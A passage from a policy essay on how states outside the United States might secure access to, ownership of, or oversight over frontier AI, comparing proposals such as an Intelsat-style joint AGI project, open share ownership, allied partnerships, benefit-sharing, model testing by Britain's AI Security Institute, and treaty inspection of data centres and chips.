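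Leading and lagging states want different guarantees. A leader would much rather promise not to abuse its advantage than give it up. Lagging states have reason to distrust this promise, because it covers only the weapons the parties can foresee when they sign. By the time someone invents an unforeseen weapon, the lagging states will be too weak to renegotiate, which is the commitment problem again. They may therefore insist on a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have some leverage. But a leader that is confident of pulling ahead has little reason to agree.

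William MacAskill proposes a more complete bargain in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States and eight other countries would found a joint project to build artificial general intelligence. Countries outside it would be "in good standing" if they didn't attack members' computer systems or train models above a set amount of computation without permission. They could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a fraction of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Like the American offer to South Korea, this one comes with a threat, since a country that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade.

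This offer is attractive to a poor country with no prospect of building frontier AI, because the country would give up very little. It is riskier for India or Brazil. The project would choose which models outsiders can use and could keep its best cyber model for members. Members would also decide whether a country was still in good standing. Each founding member would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to seize the project, but outsiders would have no such protection. If the founders agreed to break their promises, nobody else could stop them.

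The timing is also bad for outsiders. The draft treaty is temporary, and members would write the permanent one within five years of achieving AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. Outsiders would stop training now but learn the final terms only later, when the project might already be far stronger than they are. MacAskill published the proposal as unfinished work and expects many details to be wrong. He could reduce this risk by setting outsiders' permanent terms at the start.

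Plans to export American AI are much less ambitious. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) recommends that Washington focus on treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South. Washington would organise American companies into consortia, help finance projects and use diplomacy to address concerns about sovereignty. According to the Atlantic Council, the government's American AI Export Program offers loans and technical help through the Peace Corps, and lets partners' AI companies take part alongside American ones. These measures would make it easier for a country to start using American AI but would not stop the Commerce Department from ending that use.

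Leicht, who worked on the first of these plans, thinks a complete cut-off would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. That should make a permanent cut-off of a major customer unlikely. The risk of such damage is less likely to prevent short cut-offs, because American companies have not visibly lost many customers over the June order, which lasted 18 days.

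### What governments actually promised in 2025 and 2026

None of the main alliance texts of these two years contains a guarantee of access to frontier AI or a promise not to use AI against a partner. NATO's members do have a general commitment to defend each other under Article 5. They called it "ironclad" at The Hague in June 2025, according to Ukrinform's *NATO reaffirms Article 5 commitment*, and again at Ankara in July 2026.

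The Ankara summit took place a week after the United States lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, NATO leaders wrote that they were "adopting powerful AI models", but did not mention who would supply them or who could withdraw them. But Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported that European allies had been demanding access to Mythos and that at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even evaluate it. She expected the subject to come up only in informal conversations at the summit.

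In December 2025, the members of Pax Silica came a little closer to a guarantee when they wrote that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology (*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). But they committed only to try, and they didn't define "trusted partners".

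In late June 2026, 35 economies signed a further statement at the second Pax Silica summit, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "intend" to expand access to computing power and "endeavor" to help investment cross borders. They met while the United States was still blocking their citizens from Anthropic's two newest models. Bean considers Pax Silica valuable but notes that critics call it non-binding and too centred on the United States.

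The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 commits its signatories more firmly to protecting technology than to sharing it. The ten signatories agreed to safeguard AI technology against theft and "acquisition by hostile actors", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). This obligation mostly benefits the United States, which has the most to lose from theft, but it hasn't deterred others. Washington expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

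Allies had asked for something stronger. At the G7 summit in France, days after the June order, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology's potential should be available to all countries (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could switch off their models overnight. The summit ended without an agreement (Clubic, *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*).

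The closest thing to an access guarantee is an unwritten assurance to India, which has no defence treaty with the United States. On 24 June 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry, met Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica. Krishnan told reporters the Americans had assured him that access to technology "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Helberg didn't repeat this in public. He spoke of a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models, according to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*.

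The United States gave this assurance while it was still cutting Indian users off. Even if Washington keeps its word from now on, the promise covers only access India already has, so India could keep an old model and never get the next one. Six days after the meeting, Indian government sources said Washington wanted some restrictions on AI before distributing it widely, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). Krishnan said India would have to wait and see, and ETV Bharat's *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off* (2026) quotes him as wanting at least three or four reliable suppliers for important technologies. He evidently didn't think the assurance was a reason to stop hedging.

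| Commitment | Defence | No use of AI or force against the partner | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Article 5 | Yes, by means that each ally chooses | No | No |
| Budapest Memorandum | No | Force ruled out | Only a ban on economic pressure |
| Sovereignty guarantee | No | Yes | No |
| Balance-of-power guarantee | No | Indirectly, by limiting the lead | In some versions |
| Forethought's offer to non-members | No | Yes | To models the project selects |
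| American assurance to India | No | No | Only to what India already has |
| Pax Silica Declaration | No | No | An aim |

### What would tie the host's hands

American soldiers in West Germany made the nuclear guarantee easier to believe, because a Soviet attack would have killed thousands of them and no president could have ignored that. An access guarantee also needs something that makes it difficult or impossible to break. A model that the partner can run on its own chips and the host can't recall would be the strongest protection. Data centres on the partner's territory are weaker, because they only give the company a reason to lobby against a cut-off.

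A very large American lead would affect the three promises differently. It could make the promise of defence more credible, because an American government whose AI could stop any attack on Chicago would risk little by defending Hamburg. France's doubts grew when the American lead shrank. But a government that safe would also need allies less, and Waltz thought dominant powers become less dependable when nothing threatens them. The promise not to use AI against a partner would lose most of its value, since nobody could punish the United States for breaking it. An access guarantee would also weaken if AI made the American economy so productive that foreign sales hardly mattered.

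Elections are a more immediate problem than a runaway lead. A president can't stop a successor from taking a different view, and even treaties can be ended. The United States agreed with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences in 1972, then withdrew in 2002. It signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954, and President Carter ended it 25 years later. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, but no law can make a president fully commit to defending an ally.

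These treaties did provide notice. The United States gave Russia six months' warning before it left the missile treaty, and it gave Taiwan a year. Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice in June 2026. Congress could pass a law requiring the Commerce Department to give partner governments notice and written reasons before it restricts a model they are already using. A later Congress could repeal the law, but not within hours. The government would want an exception for emergencies and would be tempted to call every cut-off an emergency, so the exception should expire after a week or two unless someone outside the department renews it.

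The invented numbers from the earlier fallback calculation give an estimate of how much a partner would have to trust such a promise. In that example, a fallback is worth its cost when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 12.5%. Suppose the chance is 20% without a guarantee and 10% with one that works. A country that is certain the guarantee works should drop its fallback, and will be 0.9 a year better off than it was with the fallback and no guarantee. If the guarantee is worthless, dropping the fallback leaves the country 0.6 a year worse off than keeping it. The country should drop the fallback only if it is more than 75% sure that the guarantee works, because at 75% its estimate of the risk is exactly 12.5%.

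That is a lot of confidence to have in an unwritten assurance, and the example's assumptions favor the guarantee. If a cut-off during a crisis would cause a loss of 15 instead of 5, the country should keep its fallback even if it is certain that the guarantee halves the risk. The same is true if the fallback is an open-weight model that costs 0.2 a year to keep ready. A credible guarantee could lead a country to cancel an expensive national model, but would rarely be a good reason to give up a cheap fallback.

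## Can a share of ownership and votes win other states' consent?

Under a guarantee, the host stays in charge and other states have to trust it. A share in the developer of frontier AI would make those states part owners, and a vote would let them influence some decisions before the host makes them. Proposals range from a treaty organisation whose members are governments to a listed company whose shares anyone can buy. One is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite network that the US government protected from European competition in the 1960s by restricting launches.

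### How Intelsat shared control

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the satellites alone, and no foreign government was pressing it hard to share them.

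The US government wanted partners for political reasons. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own network and would probably have connected only rich countries, where most of the traffic was. The government also wanted to reach poorer countries to win them over from the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on them would have undermined that effort. It also needed other governments to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations.

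In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to set up the satellite system with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim terms in August 1964. Votes depended on each country's expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls counted, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share. Forethought gives Comsat's starting share as 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, but these figures don't quite fit together. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion. That would have reduced a 60.1% share to 49.9%, which is below the minimum, while a starting share of 61% would fit.

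Comsat could win any ordinary vote alone, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5, so Comsat also needed some European votes. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. The United States had insisted on including the three countries as a counterweight to the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

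The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they didn't have the technology. They settled for satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the technical data and a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later.

Intelsat's other members got changes they had sought in the definitive agreements, which took effect in February 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and gave every member country one vote in a new assembly. The American company Comsat had to hand over management to Intelsat itself by 1979. Members could also set up separate regional systems if they followed an agreed procedure.

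The partners stayed because Intelsat worked and they had no better alternative. Its satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and Intersputnik, the Soviet rival founded in 1971, remained small. The new terms also gave the partners more influence just as they were becoming able to leave. European governments still approved their own rocket, Ariane, five months after those terms took effect. More votes in Intelsat gave them no control over American rockets. In the 1980s regional systems such as Eutelsat competed with Intelsat, and in 2001 its members privatised it.

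An AI project might not repeat this history. The United States gave up future control of Intelsat partly because it expected to lose some of its advantage anyway. Ikenberry thinks this is when a leading state has most reason to restrain itself. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has less reason to promise a renegotiation, and its partners have less reason to believe such a promise. But the United States needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips for AI, whereas it needed no allied technology for its satellites. Allies can therefore demand more at the start of an AI project than the Europeans could in 1964, and they should, because their position may get worse.

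### The votes in an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project, by William MacAskill, borrows heavily from Intelsat. The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence, and the other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join, but it could join later.

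Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, a limit the project could change. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Non-members that follow the project's rules, called states in good standing, would get 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments and to companies. If each percentage point cost $10 billion, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other founders an average of about $19 billion each. Even $19 billion is well above the public money the EU has offered for all its AI gigafactories.

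Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Major decisions include choosing the company that develops AGI, deciding when to deploy a model or release its weights, setting limits on whose instructions it follows, and changing the treaty. The United States could block any decision by itself, and any four founders could block a major one. For example, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could stop a deployment that all five English-speaking founders wanted.

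Companies' shares carry no vote, which makes the two-thirds rule easier to meet than if all the equity voted. If it all did, the founders' combined 67% would exceed the threshold by only a third of a point. Losing one of the eight smaller founders, assuming they had equal shares, would leave the others with 65.1%, and Washington would have to find votes elsewhere. MacAskill doesn't make clear whether the 10% reserved for states in good standing would vote. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that it would not.

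| Whose equity votes | Total voting equity | American share of votes | Further points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| The founders' and the 23%, if governments buy all of it | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| The founders' and the reserved 10%, if companies buy all of the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States alone would have at least two-thirds of the votes whenever the total was 78 points or less. This would be true on the project's first day, before it had sold any of the 23%. If the reserved equity didn't vote, this would stay true until other governments had bought more than 11 points.

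The rule requiring six founders is therefore the main protection against American control, at least in the early years. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight in an unfinished draft, but allied negotiators would have to correct it.

Even with this rule, Washington would need the support of only five of the other eight founders. Most of them depend on it for their defence, and it could threaten them one at a time. The list of major decisions doesn't include suspending a member's access to a model it already uses. If that counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could use a vote to suspend a member's access, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic's foreign users by letter in June 2026. The treaty would also need a clause stating that American export law doesn't override the project's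 decisions, because half the project's data centres would be in the United States and its contractors would probably be American.

MacAskill thinks Washington might agree to share control in return for money, foreign engineers and first claim on advanced chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. He expects these threats to become more plausible if governments believe AGI is close, but by then the United States might already own the chips it needed. American companies that didn't get the contract would also have to give up frontier training, and they would probably lobby hard against the treaty.

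### Shares in an American company

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a less drastic change. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. He thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this, and doesn't say whether one company or several would be better.

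The version with one American company would affect other states most. "AGI Corp" would be listed on a stock exchange and could buy its competitors. Friendly governments might give it subsidies and restrict rivals' access to chips. Foreign governments could own shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. The company would also put some of its data centres abroad, which would make the company harder to seize.

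Some shares could carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the others might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but these classes could easily concentrate the votes. If 90 of every 100 shares were class A, nine class B and one class C, class C shareholders would have 85% of the votes and receive 1% of the profits, while class A shareholders would have 7.6% of the votes and receive 90% of the profits.

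The plan's main advantage is that it needs no treaty and little public money. Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. This is an improvement, but it would make little difference to a country whose citizens own almost no shares.

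Bostrom concedes that foreign shareholdings wouldn't be enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects. Even rivals that had invested heavily and trusted the US government to respect their property might continue, because the government could still refuse to sell them the most powerful systems. He hopes only that owning shares would make them hurry a little less.

Allies would have the same problem, because a shareholder has no right to use the product. Foreigners already own shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which have both invested in Anthropic. Owning those shares did not keep Anthropic's newest models available to them in June 2026.

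Shares could still be useful insurance. If an AI company took business from a country's own firms, the company's shares would probably rise and make up for some of the loss. But late buyers would pay a lot for this protection. Anthropic was worth over $900 billion in June 2026, so 1% of it would have cost at least $9 billion. The researcher Wei Dai, who turned down an invitation to invest when Anthropic was worth about $1 billion, objected that Bostrom's plan would reward founders and early investors for making the world less safe.

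Bostrom replied that governments should presume against taking property from people who had followed the existing rules, though they could tax very large gains more heavily. Such taxes would do little for a foreign government with the same complaint, because AGI Corp would pay them mainly to the United States. He acknowledges that other countries might therefore prefer an organisation like Intelsat.

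### An allied partnership in which Washington decides

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects the United States to reject any arrangement in which it could be outvoted. He proposes a partnership of the American government, allied governments and private companies. Allies would help pay for it and supply chips, energy and researchers. Washington would inform and consult them but make the decisions itself, and they could object or leave.

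His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Its foreign partners fell into three tiers, largely according to how much they paid. A partner's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts it could bid for and how soon it got the aircraft. He acknowledges that the programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The AI partnership would start small:

1. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and build a computing centre in the United States.
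2. They would train one frontier model. Allied users would either get remote access to it or use copies run by licensed organisations in their own countries.
3. If this worked, the partners would buy the next generation of chips and train a larger model, and the licensed organisations could take over the older chips.
4. Eventually chipmakers would sell their newest products first, or even only, to the partnership. Private developers that wanted to work at the frontier would have to join.

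A licensed copy of the model in the Netherlands or Japan would protect its users better than remote access does, especially if the US government couldn't switch it off remotely. Allies' influence over decisions would depend on their ability to leave the partnership. It would need new money and chips every year or two, so allies could regularly threaten to leave. But an ally that left would lose access to a computing centre it had helped pay for.

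Belfield thinks the allies could respond to exclusion by starting their own project, with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this a distant second best because the East Asian members rely on the United States for defence.

The F-35 programme also showed how easily the leader can remove a partner. Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it. In July 2019 the United States expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air defence system, and withheld the jets Turkey had ordered. The United States had a serious concern, that the Russian system might have gathered information about the F-35, but Turkey had no vote on whether this justified expulsion. An ally that bought Chinese systems while taking part in a joint AI project could be removed in a similar way.

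This plan would give allies less formal power than MacAskill's, since no group of them could block a deployment, but it would be much easier for an American president to accept. It may be a reasonable deal for an ally that mainly wants early access to good models, but an ally that fears what the United States might do with AGI would need more than consultation.

### Payments without votes

Benefit-sharing means giving other countries part of what AI earns, or access to some of what it can do, without giving them control. MacAskill's plan reserves 10% of the project's equity for this. Half of that equity would be split equally among eligible countries and the other half by population.

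Suppose 180 countries with a combined 7.5 billion people qualified and the project made $1 trillion a year in profit. India would receive about $10 billion, or roughly $7 a person. A country with one million people would receive about $280 million, or $280 a person. In a small, poor country, that could pay for a good part of the health service. But India's software and IT companies earn more than $200 billion a year from exports, and AGI could take much of that business. The project's profits would have to be many times larger for India's share to make up for the loss.

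The form of the benefits also matters. The host can stop paying dividends, or withdraw access to a model at any time. Money that a country has already received is much safer if the country keeps it out of the host's reach. When the Taliban took power in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York.

Belfield mentions two reasons for rich countries to share the benefits of AI. Everyone bears some of the risk, so everyone has a claim to some of the gains. Poorer countries may also have something to trade. Rich countries need help preventing misuse of AI abroad, and AI training data might justify a bargain like the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement under which countries that supply plants and microbes can claim part of what others earn from them. However, poorer countries' bargaining position is weak because companies have already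 collected much of the training data.

Paying countries to stop frontier training also rewards them for starting it or threatening to. India could demand more if it first started a frontier project of its own, while Ghana could not credibly threaten to start one. A fixed formula like MacAskill's avoids rewarding such threats but gives the countries most able to build frontier AI little reason to sign.

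### Can shareholders restrain the host?

Governments worry about their security as well as their share of the profits. A country could own a tenth of AGI Corp and still find that the American military had used the company's systems to disable its air defences. Bostrom replies that other realistic arrangements, such as an American government project, would leave foreigners with even less. Governments that wanted more protection could add arms control agreements or promises not to attack one another. That seems right, but then the agreements would provide the security, and the shares would only make the agreements easier to accept.

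Votes could help more directly. MacAskill's draft treaty suggests rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, and the founders could block attempts to weaken those rules. For Germany or Japan, that power might be worth more than the dividends.

The host could also seize the project once it succeeded. Bostrom gives a precedent in a later version of his paper. In 1943 and 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to cooperate fully on atomic energy and to continue after the war unless both sides decided to stop. Congress ended the cooperation in 1946 with the McMahon Act, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Even a treaty ratified by the Senate offers limited protection, because American courts will follow a later law that contradicts it.

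Bostrom thinks private shares would be safer than treaty rights. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue. Wealthy American shareholders would also have their own reasons to oppose a seizure.

This is a good argument for expecting compensation, but money might not be what the owners want. Bostrom's paper itself describes how the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 and took them within ten years, after gold was discovered there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money, which has since grown to about $2 billion, because they want the land back. A foreign government might likewise win its case over AGI Corp without getting AGI.

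Washington also does not need to seize the company to cut off foreign users. It can issue an export order, which leaves every shareholder's property in place. Lost profits might give shareholders a reason to protest, but American owners would lose little if the order affected only one small country.

Bostrom, like MacAskill, would also consider giving partner governments shutdown switches, which would make a seizure less useful to the host whatever the courts decided.

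### Secrecy and foreign partners

American officials would also object, because every new partner gives spies another way in. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Belfield says he haunts discussions of joint projects, but notes that several Americans also spied for Moscow.

He argues that careful design could reduce the risk. The United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. His plan would put the computing centre in the United States, under the protection of American security agencies. In 2024 he judged that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone the best foreign intelligence services, so a well-guarded allied project might leak less than private companies did. Bostrom notes that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would be much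 harder to protect.

Strict security would slow the work, because staff would need intrusive background checks and might have to work in small, windowless rooms without their phones. It could also undermine the partners' votes. A Dutch minister who must vote on deploying a model needs to know what it can do. If only vetted Americans can test it, she has to rely on what the US government tells her.

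### States outside the founding group

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought's text admits this is unjust to most people but defends it as possibly the only feasible way for other countries to get any real control. Belfield would exclude rivals such as China altogether because he thinks the risk of theft is too high.

Middle powers outside the group could try to buy a stake. Under MacAskill's plan, any country with more than 1% of the investment gets a seat on the board of governors. At $10 billion per percentage point, India or Saudi Arabia could afford a seat, but Ghana could not. Middle powers would gain most by acting together. If a dozen governments each bought one percentage point early on, the United States would no longer have two-thirds of the votes by itself, even if the reserved equity didn't vote. The founders could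 refuse to admit them only by a major decision, which four founders could block.

The usual reply to the objection that some countries can't afford a seat is that an American project without partners would offer them even less. They may well accept the money and the access for that reason. But they would be acquiescing without consenting, and would probably look for another supplier whenever one became available.

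Intelsat suggests that this might not matter much for the poorest states. The United States kept developing countries out of the 1964 talks because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Many joined later anyway, because membership gave them a useful service and they had no satellites to give up. Most countries today have no frontier AI project to give up either. India and Brazil would give up more, because they might be able to build something valuable within ten years.

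Intelsat's interim agreement also provided that every party to the later, definitive agreement, including latecomers, would have a chance to help determine policy. MacAskill's draft provides only that permanent arrangements will follow. Adding a similar promise would require the founders to give up little at first, and would give a country like Indonesia a better reason to join before it knew the final terms.

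## Can inspection and shared oversight replace trust in the host?

Other states could also supervise a provider without owning any of it. Shared oversight lets them see, test, approve or stop what the provider does. The table lists its main forms, starting with those that give outsiders the least power.

| Form | What outsiders can do | What it protects them against | What the host could still do |
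|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Read test results and incident reports | Surprise | Leave things out |
| Testing before release | Run the model themselves | Dangerous flaws in a product | Cut them off, or use a better model in secret |
| Inspection on site | Enter data centres and check chips and records | Secret breaches of an agreed limit | Breach the limit openly |
| Veto | Refuse permission for a decision | Decisions against their interests | Ignore the refusal |
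| Off-switch | Stop the system, whatever the host wants | Seizure or misuse by the host | Use chips that the switch doesn't reach |

Even information about how models are tested is scarce. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for evaluating advanced models, but it planned to give the details only to the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An allied government could therefore learn that a model had passed without knowing what the test was. Gizmodo reported doubts about whether CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, could keep publishing its findings.

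### How Britain lost and regained early access

Britain went further than most countries by testing American models itself. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, has more than a hundred technical experts, according to a speech by the country's AI minister (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). American companies gave it new models voluntarily because its staff found flaws the companies could fix before release, and Britain learned early what attackers might soon be able to do. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

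On 16 June 2026, four days after the American order against Anthropic, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable. The minister offered this as proof that Britain was no bystander (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

This privilege ended less than three months later, on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Around the same time, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5. The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI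 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. His institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

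It is unclear whether the White House also prompted Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the White House's request led to that decision. But Anthropic withheld the model more than three weeks before Politico's report, and nobody has published the date of the request.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles with helping to secure the change. Neither government has said whether Britain gave anything in return.

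Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but the real length could be quite different. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as saying that Britain had worked to "retain" its access, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never admitted to a general loss of it. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies that Washington had reportedly asked to hold back, so his announcement doesn't show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

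Even a short delay can defeat the purpose of such tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 22 September. Testers can still find flaws in a model after it is public, but attackers can find them too.

No one has reported that the British institute did anything to forfeit its access. That access depended on the company's permission, and the company was willing to follow its own government's wishes. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". To regain access, Britain also needed a campaign that involved a minister, the king and a prime minister's visit to New York, and Ghana or Peru could not have mounted a similar one.

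Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If Washington then withheld a model from the institute, the company would have a reason to complain, because it would lose British sales until the hold ended. But like the EU's AI Act, such a law would also deprive local users of the model, and it couldn't override an American export order.

The British government has so far relied on persuasion. In early December, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, used a Downing Street statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, to propose a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Independent experts would check how developers manage risks, and other countries could draw on the British institute's expertise. Trump had already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

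Better access also wouldn't settle whether a model is safe, because the model could still have dangerous abilities that the institute's tests didn't reveal. In a letter quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

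### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and can see how the company trains and uses unreleased models. This addresses one weakness of the British arrangement, under which the institute tested whatever the company chose to send. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same.

In November Anthropic's chief executive went further and proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) lists his main proposals, none of which gives a foreign government a role. Evaluators would have "employee-like access", and a government could block models that independent tests found unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new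 model to develop its successor.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name the person who oversees it. The reported terms do not require an auditor who finds a company ignoring its own rules to tell foreign governments such as Japan's or Germany's.

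Foreign governments could benefit if evaluators were free to publish what they found. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to make it safer and more secure. Foreign governments now have to take his word for it, but an evaluator with access to the company's computers could confirm the claim and publish the finding.

Allies might ask to place one of their own experts among the evaluators. That would give them a direct source of information, but only while the host allowed it. The June 2026 order covered foreigners employed by Anthropic in the United States, so a British evaluator in San Francisco would have lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone in London.

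### What inspectors could check

Inspectors with a treaty right to enter data centres would be harder to exclude than guests, since turning them away would break the treaty. They could count the chips, compare the electricity used with the declared work and examine records of training runs. Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a compact record of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, and the developer would have to show that its declared training run could have produced the records on those chips.

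Random checks can be effective even in an enormous data centre. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the developer used only 0.1% of its chips, that chance would fall to about 26%, but the run would take much longer.

Inspection works only for chips that inspectors know about. A government could hide a data centre, and forbidden work might not look unusual even in a declared one. Training a model to find software flaws so that banks can repair them looks much like training one to attack banks. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to study the training data and the finished model, which the company would regard as its most valuable secrets.

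### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced a similar problem with atomic energy in 1946. Only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them. In January the UN General Assembly created a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons while allowing peaceful uses. American advisers led by David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, reported in March that inspection alone would not work. A state that ran its own reactors and uranium plants could secretly divert material to bombs, and its engineers would always know the plants better than visiting inspectors.

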